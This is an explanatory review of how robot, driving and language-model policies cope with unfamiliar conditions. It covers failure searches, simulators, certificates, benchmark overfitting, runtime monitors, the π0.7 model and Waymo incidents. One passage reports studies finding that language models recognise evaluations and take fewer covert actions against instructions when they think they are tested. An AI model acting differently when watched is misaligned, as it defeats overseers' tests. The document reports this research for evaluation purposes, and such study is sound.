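Random testing is inefficient at finding rare failures because nearly all trials succeed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead trained a second network to predict which starting situations would make a policy fail. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from weaker versions saved earlier in its training. They then tested the final policy in the situations the network predicted were most likely to cause failure. This method found failures many times faster than random testing in simulated driving and simulated humanoid control.

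A search picks unusual situations, so its raw failure rate is much higher than the rate in normal use. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often each situation normally occurs. Suppose an icy junction comes up in one delivery in 1,000, and the search tests it 100 times and finds 20 failures. The junction then adds 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 to the overall failure rate, or one failure in 5,000 deliveries. With random testing, the engineers would have needed about 5,000 deliveries to see the first such failure.

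Searches have also found failures that ordinary testing might never have revealed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three.

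A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a better search might find some. Tseng and colleagues' defended programs, for example, would have looked safe if tested only with the old attacks. A search can also find failures that don't matter, such as one caused by a pedestrian moving at an impossible speed, so someone has to decide which situations are realistic.

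### Reconstructed simulations

Physical trials are slow, so researchers increasingly rebuild a real scene in a simulator and run the policy there. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this from a single video. The system identifies the objects, generates a three-dimensional model of each, estimates physical properties such as mass and friction, and places everything where it was in the video. It can then rearrange the objects or replace them with others of the same kind, so researchers can test the policy under changes that would take hours to set up by hand.

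Testing a policy in a simulator is useful only if success there predicts success in reality. To check this, researchers run several policies in both and compare the success rates using two statistics. The correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the simulator misranks the policies. For each policy, researchers find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. They then average these differences over all the policies, so zero means a perfect ranking. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, Ranawaka and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018.

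A simulator can rank policies correctly and still misestimate their success rates. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reconstructed a table-top setup for a cheap robot arm and tested five policies that had never trained on real data from that setup. The simulated ranking matched the real one exactly, but the simulator overstated the policies' success rates by between 9 and 31 percentage points. *DREAM* (2026) also obtained a perfect ranking, of three policies on two tasks, but its simulator mostly understated their success rates, by 7 to 14 points. Because the errors differ in both size and direction, no standard correction works. The correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't reveal such errors either. If three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real trials and in 50%, 70% and 90% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1 even though the simulator overstates every rate by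 30 points.

A simulator can also rank a few policies correctly by luck. Three policies have six possible orders, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. With five policies, the chance falls to one in 120. Even so, Hickok's 95% interval for the rank violation runs from zero to 0.169, so the ranking could still contain some substantial mistakes. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on only one task, in which two policies succeeded both in the simulator and in reality, and a third failed in both.

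To correct a simulator's bias, engineers need some real trials in matching situations, because more simulated episodes only give a more precise measure of how well a policy does in the simulator. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), additional episodes narrowed the statistical uncertainty, and the correlation with real success was at least 0.897 on every task. Even with a high correlation, a simulator can be biased. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated episodes. In 50 situations that the engineers also set up in reality, it succeeds 39 times in simulation and 30 times on the real robot, so the simulator overestimates success by 18 points. Subtracting those 18 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 62%, and most of its uncertainty comes from the 50 real trials.

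A simulator that has passed such a check may still fail in another setting. SIMPLER is an established simulator whose creators had shown that it could rank real policies, but in a study with 1,115 real trials that Hickok describes, its ranking agreed only weakly with the real one. Ranawaka and colleagues found that the correlation for PolaRiS, a competing system, was more than 0.59 lower than for their own, but they left out a brief round of extra training on simulated images that improves PolaRiS's results, so the comparison is not entirely even. The main weakness of reconstruction for testing robustness is that engineers can check the simulator only against places they have already visited, but want to use it to predict what will happen somewhere new.

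### Estimates from logged data

Records of real episodes contain no simulator error, and engineers can sometimes use one policy's records to estimate how another would perform. The standard method is importance sampling, which Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) brought to reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. If episode i had return Gᵢ, the estimated return of the new policy is

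(1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would have taken all the actions in that episode, divided by the probability that the old policy would take them.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a certain bridge 10% of the time and otherwise takes a longer route, and its engineers are considering a policy that always crosses the bridge. In 1,000 logged deliveries, about 100 used the bridge. Each of these gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the others get a weight of zero. Averaging the weighted results over all 1,000 deliveries gives an estimate of the new policy's performance that is correct on average and requires no new deliveries.

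The method fails for long episodes. If the old policy chose randomly between two streets at ten junctions and the new policy makes a fixed choice at each, only one logged delivery in 1,024 will match the new policy throughout, so a log of 10,000 deliveries contains about ten useful ones. The log also can't be used to evaluate a policy that crosses the bridge if the old policy never did, just as the robot that always went to bridge 1 never learned about bridge 2.

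Weights can also adjust for a recorded change in the environment, just as the hospital's calculation adjusted for patients' ages. Suppose it rained during 2% of 1,000 logged deliveries, and in the new town it rains 40% of the time. Each rainy delivery gets a weight of 40/2 = 20 and each dry one a weight of 60/98, or about 0.61. The estimate then depends heavily on the 20 rainy deliveries. Its effective sample size, by a standard formula, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², is about 120, so it is about as uncertain as an estimate from 120 equally weighted deliveries. As with the hospital, the estimate is wrong if rain itself has a different effect in the new town.

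### Certificates

All these methods examine a limited number of episodes, but a certificate can cover an unlimited number because it replaces sampling with a proof. The usual kind is a function C that assigns a number to each state. C is negative in every unsafe state. Along the policy's path, C stays at or above zero and falls by at least a fixed amount ε at each step until the policy reaches its goal. If C is 12 at the start and ε is 0.5, the policy must reach the goal within 24 steps, because otherwise C would fall below zero, and it can't enter an unsafe state on the way. If engineers can prove that these conditions hold from every possible starting state, the guarantee covers all of them without any trials. But the proof applies only to the equations that describe the robot and the street, so it doesn't cover ice if the equations leave it out.

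Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, adapted certificates to compare how well different policies generalise. They consider a sequence of tasks in which the start, the goal or both move by a fixed amount each time. For example, a car may have to drive around an obstacle to a parking place that is one unit further left in each new task. A planning program supplies routes for the first few tasks, including some that end in a collision. Subramanian and colleagues then train a network to produce a value C(s, i) for each state s in task i, with a penalty for breaking any of four conditions:

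1. C is zero or more in the safe states along the routes.
2. Along each successful route, C falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the car reaches the goal.
3. C is lower at the start of each task than it was at the goal of the task before.
4. C is negative in every unsafe state.

They prove that if a function meets all four conditions for a set of routes, every route in the set reaches its goal safely. The proof is the argument above, that C can't fall forever without becoming negative, and it is negative only where the car has crashed.

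The theorem covers only the routes used to build the certificate. For new tasks, Subramanian and colleagues ran each policy and calculated the percentage of states in which it broke a condition. They trained policies with various learning methods on the first 4 or 5 tasks of each sequence and tested them on the next 6 to 15. In every experiment, policies with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. In environments with obstacles, violations exceeded 90% in some runs, even for methods designed to generalise.

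Part of this agreement arises because every step after a collision counts as a violation, so a policy that crashes automatically gets a high percentage. The network that calculates C was also trained on only the first few tasks, so it has to generalise to the later ones just as the policies do. The method's practical advantage is that it can mark the step at which a policy stopped making progress, whereas a success rate shows only that the policy failed. But for new tasks it is only an indicator and does not provide the guarantee that the word "certificate" suggests.

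### When a good score misleads

Even a large and careful test can mislead if its cases resemble the training data too closely. Many robot policies are trained and tested in the same simulator, and NVIDIA warns that a high score may show only that the policy has memorised the setup. According to Hickok, a policy for the popular LIBERO benchmark scored almost as well as the best published ones when it received a task number instead of a written instruction, so a high score on LIBERO is little evidence that a policy understands instructions. Hickok's benchmark separates 48 objects that appear in training, 43 new objects of familiar types, and 47 objects of entirely new types, 37 of which are kept private so that they can't end up in anyone's training data.

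A second problem develops as researchers repeatedly adjust their methods to improve their scores on the same benchmark. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 policies on 70 trials each, and all of them have a true success rate of 80%. The luckiest will typically succeed in about 62 trials, or 89%. If the laboratory publishes that policy's score, it reports a 9-point improvement that doesn't exist. The same thing happens more slowly when a field keeps the methods that score well and drops the rest. Hickok cites an audit of five robot benchmarks that found signs of this gradual overfitting, along with claimed improvements too small to be statistically convincing.

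The best-known check of this problem was more encouraging. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs for ImageNet, an image collection that researchers had used for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that had done best on the old photographs generally also did best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because of years of tuning. Robot benchmarks have far fewer test cases, so they may be easier to overfit. Laboratories can guard against this by choosing between policies on one set of contexts and reporting the score on another, as Hickok does.

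The third problem is that a model may recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that it rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats. Models released since early 2025 may be better at this.

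Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions against their instructions when they reason that they are being tested. A low rate of bad behaviour in a test may therefore underestimate the rate in real use. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a policy that responds to a cue found only in tests, such as an implausibly tidy set of files, will behave differently where the cue is missing, as the imitation-trained car does without its brake light.

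### Monitors after deployment

Since no test covers everything, engineers can also run a monitor alongside the policy. If the monitor detects an unfamiliar situation or a likely failure, the robot can slow down, stop or call a person. Many monitors calculate a score, such as the disagreement among several copies of a policy or the error of a model that predicts the next observation, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

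To set the threshold, the engineers might record the highest score in each of 99 successful episodes and use the fifth-highest of these. If the next episode takes place under the same conditions and also succeeds, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. This limits false alarms under familiar conditions but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will raise an alarm under unfamiliar ones.

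Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deliveries will fail, and the monitor warns before 9 of them. If it also raises false alarms in 5% of the other 990 deliveries, or about 50, only about one alarm in seven is correct. If everything in a new town looks slightly strange, the share of false alarms may rise so far that the operators start to ignore the alarms.

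The opposite error, treating unfamiliar inputs as familiar, is more dangerous. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the training images, so a monitor based on this score would have treated the unfamiliar images as especially familiar. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that classifiers' uncertainty estimates became less reliable as images moved further from the training data. Estimates from groups of independently trained networks remained the most reliable. Other scores can fail too, including the prediction errors in *stable-worldmodel* and the observation counts in Wibowo and colleagues'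 example of a swapped camera.

More recently, *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes Precog-RM, a system that predicts, while a language-model agent is still working, whether it will succeed. The system converts each of the agent's actions, and each response from its environment, into a list of numbers, and combines these into a single point that represents the attempt so far. It needs a few finished attempts at the same task, some successful and some failed. It averages each group into a reference point, then estimates the chance of success from the new attempt's distance to each of the two. If neither outcome reaches a chosen level of confidence, it makes no prediction.

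With that level set at 90%, Precog-RM made an early prediction for 45% of attempts at customer-service tasks, and 84% of these predictions were correct. On a benchmark of software function calls, it made a prediction for 37% of attempts, and 90% of these were correct. In a simulated clinic, its predictions were hardly better than chance. It abstained more often there, but with the level set at 80% it still made a confident prediction for a quarter of the attempts.

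Precog-RM adapted fairly well to agents it had not trained on. When it was trained on data from two language models and tested on a third, its average AUROC was 0.835, compared with about 0.86 when the training data included the third model. On an unfamiliar benchmark, however, it did no better than an untrained copy of the same network, and adding data from more benchmarks didn't help. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to cut short unpromising attempts during training, not to supervise agents in use, and it predicts outcomes rather than detecting unfamiliar situations. It also relies on finished attempts at the same task, which a deployed monitor would not have on its first day in a new environment.

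A learned monitor has its own training distribution, so engineers have to test it under changed conditions, as they would the policy. The most useful measurement is how often it misses the policy's failures under kinds of change that weren't used to set its threshold. Engineers should also check whether the monitor and the policy fail together. If they share a network or a camera, fog may cause both to miss the same pedestrian.

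## How well do robots and self-driving cars cope with places they were not trained in?

The best robot policies can now do household work in homes that were not in their training data, though less reliably than they do familiar tasks. In simulation, many policies of the same type fail when a camera's position or the starting position of the robot's arm changes. Self-driving cars have a much longer real-world record, but most of it comes from cities that their companies had prepared for.

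### How engineers train a vision-language-action model

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It starts as a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text that can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots, many of them controlled remotely by people. Each training example contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and the movements that came next. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value of

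log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H | o, C),

where o stands for the recent observations, C for the instruction and any other context, and the a's for the next movements. This is behaviour cloning with a very large network, except that the network predicts a short series of movements instead of one.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent robot-control model of the same name from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion parameters, most of them from a pretrained vision-language model. A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the movements, 50 steps at a time. On most of the company's robots, 50 steps last one second, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model predicts again.

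Cloning normally requires good demonstrations, because a network trained on a mixture of good and bad ones tends to produce something in between. π0.7 also trains on failures and clumsy attempts, but each recording is labelled with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When running the model, engineers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Models with labels improved as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while models without labels could get worse when the poorer recordings were added. The poor recordings probably help for the same reason that recoveries help in simpler forms of cloning.

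### Homes that the training data did not include

Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0.5, was the company's first to attempt whole chores in unfamiliar homes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, together with much more data from other robots and the web. In three new homes, the robots then put dishes in the sink, put things away in drawers and picked up laundry.

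The researchers also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of locations, from 3 to 104, and tested them in mock homes that were not among these. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. This does not mean the robot rarely failed, since both models could have left chores unfinished.

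Smaller experiments had already shown the importance of variety. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 real-world trials. The gap between the policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training environments, so each doubling of environments cut the remaining gap by about the same fraction. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. With data from 32 environments, policies for two tasks succeeded in about 90% of trials in new places with new objects.

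Under a power law, progress is quick at first and then slows. Suppose a robot fails 40% of the time after training in 4 homes, and each doubling of the number of homes removes 30% of the remaining failures. It would fail 28% of the time with 8 homes and about 14% with 32. It would need about 5,000 homes to get down to 1%.

π0.7 had a harder test of the same kind. Ai and colleagues gave it 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, each with a sequence of three to six instructions. It followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor π0.6. The score counts individual instructions, which makes it more flattering than a count of finished jobs. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete about 73% of three-step sequences and 53% of six-step ones if its errors were independent.

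Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on a robot for which they had no folding data. They had recorded laundry folding on a light two-armed robot, then used the model to fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, using a vertical grip where the original demonstrators had often tilted the gripper. Ten experienced operators, who had also never done the task on those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. They had only three attempts each, so the operators' true success rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower, and the comparison cannot show that the robot and the people were equally good.

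Variety of tasks seems to matter as well as variety of homes. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 became much worse at short tasks it had not trained on. Removing a random 20% did much less harm. They report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it chose.

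### Was the air fryer new?

The best-known demonstration of π0.7 involved loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Ai and colleagues had collected no training demonstrations. They gave the robot one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer.

Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when the robot was told only to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person coached it through the task with a series of short instructions, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Coaching did not change the model's parameters, so the result was zero-shot in that sense. But the person did the planning, which was part of what made the task difficult.

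The engineers later used the coaching instructions to train a second model to provide the steps in place of the coach. With this model, the robot loaded the air fryer without help, and across five new tasks it did roughly as well as it had with a coach. By then, part of the system had trained on those tasks, so this result shows quick learning rather than zero-shot transfer.

Whether the task was new is disputed. After a long search through the training data, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings that involved air fryers. In one, a robot pushed the basket in, and in the other it put the basket on the counter. The company also found recordings made with a different type of arm in DROID, a public collection of robot data. It said they all looked quite different from the test and concluded that π0.7 had combined separate skills.

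The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this after examining the DROID video, in which the arm opens an air-fryer drawer and places a bottle inside. This is almost the whole task, except that the task uses a potato. On this reading, π0.7 transferred a known sequence to another robot and object, a smaller achievement than working out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

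Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they cannot say definitively which tasks are new, and that related skills may appear under other labels. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since they want the model to recombine familiar parts. That is a fair reply to a customer who only wants a potato cooked, but it is less helpful for predicting which appliance the robot will manage next, because a model that needs one close example will fail on an appliance that has none. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, says in BusinessGhana's news report *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that it is very hard to tell where the model's knowledge comes from or where it will succeed or fail. Retraining the model without the DROID recordings and repeating the air fryer test could settle the question for that appliance. The experiment that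 removed the most varied data was similar, but it tested short tasks such as scooping rice and removed far more than a few recordings.

### Changing one thing at a time

A trial in a new kitchen changes the lighting, the furniture and the camera's view all at once, so researchers can't tell which change caused a failure. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one factor at a time for ten models that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent. The averages are simple means over the ten models, several of which are versions of a single model, OpenVLA.

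| What changed | Average of ten | Lowest | Highest | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6 | 76.5 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 28.5 | 0.3 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting position | 30.5 | 4.1 | 50.3 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Image noise | 50.8 | 12.2 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 60.9 | 31.6 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Light | 61.0 | 4.4 | 91.6 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
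| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 26.8 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Background | 67.5 | 14.5 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting position reduced performance the most, and both alter the geometry of the task. If the camera moves, the same point in the image corresponds to a different place on the table. If the arm starts somewhere else, it has to make movements that the demonstrations did not contain. Most models performed far better with a new tablecloth, which does not alter the geometry.

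Part of the robustness comes from where the engineers put the cameras. OpenVLA-OFT receives one view from beside the table and another from the robot's wrist. It succeeded 59.7% of the time when the outside camera was moved, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so moving the outside camera leaves its picture unchanged. The wrist camera also accounts for much of the resistance to changes in light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models that had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, but success fell almost to zero when both views were black.

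The figure for object layout combines two changes with different effects. Adding irrelevant objects to the table did little harm to several models, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised where the objects stood. Large-scale pretraining does not prevent this if engineers then fine-tune the model on a small set of scenes in which each object stays in about the same place.

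### When an instruction makes no difference

Fei and colleagues suspected that the models tolerated reworded instructions because they made little use of the instructions at all, rather than because language pretraining had helped them understand the new wording. They tested this in two ways.

When OpenVLA-OFT was given a blank instruction, its success rate barely changed on the LIBERO tasks that vary the object, and fell substantially only on the longest tasks. When the scene stayed the same but the goal changed, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object.

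If every training scene with soup in the left-hand corner came with the instruction to pick up the soup, the image alone would determine the right movement. A model that ignored the words would then make no more errors in training than one that used them, and rewording the instruction would not harm its performance. This could also explain why the policy in Hickok's example scored well on LIBERO with a task number in place of a written instruction.

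Good performance with reworded instructions is therefore evidence of understanding only if the robot also behaves differently when the meaning changes. π0.7 passed one such test. In its training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told it to do the opposite, and it followed the instruction much more often than earlier models did. In another test, they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings contained only the reverse. For this task, π0.7 needed a second network that generated pictures of what each step should achieve.

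*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a benchmark with four language conditions: a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words, and no instruction. It compares π0.5 with ACT, a policy that does not start from a pretrained vision-language model. Changes in language hardly affected ACT, but it coped less well than π0.5 with visual changes. A policy that performs the same with random words as with the right instruction is evidently not using the instruction, so ACT's stability under language changes is not an advantage over π0.5.

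### Several changes at once

Colosseum V2 has 28 simulated tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots. It includes 19 kinds of change, including one that applies all the others together. Morgan and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each combination of task and change, and found that both policies they tested had clear weaknesses even before anything changed. They also ran policies on real robots and report that the trends matched those in simulation.

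Changes that are tolerable separately can be worse in combination. Fei and colleagues defined a measure of this. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with each change alone, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Divide each rate by the sum of all four, so that they become shares of the successes. The measure is

Δ = share with both − (share with the first) × (share with the second),

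where "share with the first" includes the cases with both changes. Suppose the four rates are 90%, 60%, 60% and 40%. Each change removes a third of the successes whether or not the other is present, and Δ = 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0. If the last rate were 20%, Δ would be about −0.03, and the negative sign would mean that the changes make each other worse. Without such a measure, a low score under two changes may only mean that each is harmful by itself.

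*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of changes on a larger scale, with 12 models. The models' average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one kind of change to 2.9 with three kinds at once. No model was the best under all three combinations examined.

Without further training, the 12 models scored an average of 32.9% on new tasks of familiar kinds and 7.2% on out-of-distribution ones. The hardest out-of-distribution tasks required new combinations of skills. The average score on these was 2.8%, and nine models scored zero. SimpleVLA-RL, which had a reported success rate of 99.1% on the LIBERO benchmark, scored 8.0% here.

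These figures look incompatible with the 60% to 80% that Ai and colleagues report for new tasks. The two groups used different tasks, one group in simulation and the other on real robots, and π0.7 trained on a far wider range of data than a model fine-tuned for LIBERO. Physical Intelligence also knows how to prompt its own model. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap. Finding out how much each contributes would require an independent test of the same models on the same tasks.

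### How much can engineers repair?

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the policy lacks the skill. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, suspected that when a camera moves, only the part of the network that interprets images goes wrong. They kept the rest of π0.5 fixed and adjusted the output F of its image network with the formula

F′ = (1 + γ)F + β.

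Here γ and β are two lists of numbers, about 4,000 in total, that rescale and shift each image feature in the same way wherever it appears. Li and colleagues fitted these numbers using a single human demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint. The success rate on LIBERO with new camera positions rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A second method, which adjusted 4.7 million parameters inside the image network, reached 90.8% and performed about as well as a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts 467 million.

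The correction was too small to have taught the robot to pick things up, so π0.5 already had most of the necessary skill and was receiving distorted information about where things were. This is encouraging for an engineer who can record a few demonstrations when installing a robot, but it doesn't help if the camera gets knocked in the middle of a job. The correction probably won't work as well for a change in the robot's starting position, because the movements themselves are then unfamiliar.

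Xiao and colleagues used their results to choose extra training data for π0.5. In held-out scenarios, its score rose by 72.4 points on new tasks and by 31.8 points under one combination of changes. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which vary one factor at a time, raised the second score by only 10.9 points, even though it used more successful demonstrations. The comparison favours training on combinations if the robot will meet them in use. But the engineers knew which weaknesses the test would measure, so the gain, as with domain randomisation, depends on somebody having foreseen the change.

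Another proposal is to build policies on networks that predict video, in the hope that a model that has learned how scenes change will depend less on the appearance of any one scene. WorldVLA, an early example that learns to predict images as well as actions, had the lowest success rates in LIBERO-Plus under changes of camera, background and noise, probably in part because it had no wrist camera. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (2026) compared newer policies that start from large video models, and the best of them succeeded in just over 80% of LIBERO-Plus trials. π0.5 was about as robust on some tasks, but it had needed a much wider range of robot data. Video pretraining may therefore reduce the range of robot data needed for robustness, but it has not yet been shown to make policies more robust than other methods do.

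### Cars in new cities

Both the appearance of the streets and the traffic rules can differ when a driving policy is used in a new place. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained planning networks on recordings from one city and tested them on recordings from another. When a network with a conventionally pretrained image component moved from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, the distance between its planned path and the human driver's path grew almost tenfold. When the image component was instead pretrained on unlabelled driving images, the distance grew by about 20%.

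In that test, the network only proposed paths for recorded scenes and never controlled the car. Its errors therefore could not compound, and the scoring penalised a network for leaving the human's path even when there was a good reason to. Still, the large difference between the two versions shows that a score from a mixture of cities can hide a weakness, because a policy tested on streets from its training cities can rely on features that only those cities share.

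Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has much more experience of real driving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The Waymo cars had considerably fewer crashes that caused injuries. This is good evidence about safety in those cities but weak evidence about zero-shot transfer, because Waymo maps each city and tests its cars there before carrying passengers.

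### Rare conditions on the road

Self-driving cars are best prepared for ordinary situations. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin had reported 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. According to a letter that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, sent to Waymo in December, some of these happened after the company had updated its software to deal with the problem. The update had evidently not covered all the situations in which the mistake occurred, and Waymo then issued a software recall. School buses are common in every city where the company operates, but encounters with a stopped bus with its warning signs out make up a tiny share of all driving, so these mistakes barely affect an average over millions of miles.

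Waymo's cars showed a different weakness during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went out across a large part of the city, and some of the cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. A car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm what it should do. That day, the cars sent so many requests at once that staff replied late, and those cars waited where they were.

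Dark traffic lights were therefore a familiar situation for each car, but it was new for so many cars to meet them at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5, so no car has to wait. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and a car that joins it after 15 minutes must wait half an hour for an answer. Testing a single car at a dark junction, however many times, would not have revealed this problem, because it came from many cars sharing the same staff.

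Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. Sending the outage information makes the policy depend less on remote staff, but it also removes a check in the conditions where the cars have the least experience. To judge whether this change is worthwhile, Waymo would have to compare the delays it prevents with any additional mistakes at dark junctions, and simulate an outage with the whole fleet on the road.

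## How well do language-model agents cope with tools and tasks they were not trained on?

Language-model agents work in software, so the changes they face are mostly in tools, instructions and tasks. Training on one family of tasks often improves an agent's performance on others, but in recent experiments the gains were much larger inside the trained families than outside them. Fine-tuning can also destroy skills a model already had.

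### How a language model becomes a policy

A language model receives text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Engineers turn the model into an agent by writing a program around it, called a harness. The harness looks for tool requests in the model's output, such as a tool's name and settings, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text.

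Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, describe a language-model agent as a policy. The state is the text the model is given, plus an image if the model accepts images, and the action is the text it writes next. Both texts have a maximum length. For example, if a customer wants to change a flight, the model's actions might be a call to a tool that looks up the booking, a call to one that changes the date, and a message to the customer. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RODS*, treat this as a partially observed problem, because the agent learns about the airline's database only through its tools.

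Engineers usually adapt a pretrained model to such work in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning on written examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a response. The other way is reinforcement learning (RL). In GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

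If 2 of 8 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful attempts. If all 8 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model with a 1% chance of success would fail all 8 attempts 92% of the time, so this kind of training works only on tasks that the model already solves occasionally.

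### What counts as unfamiliar?

Researchers can usually show only that a task was absent from their own fine-tuning of a language model, because companies rarely disclose the pretraining data of leading models. Those data probably include software manuals, discussions of popular games, and some benchmark questions with their answers. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, knew every CoinRun level that their policies had trained on.

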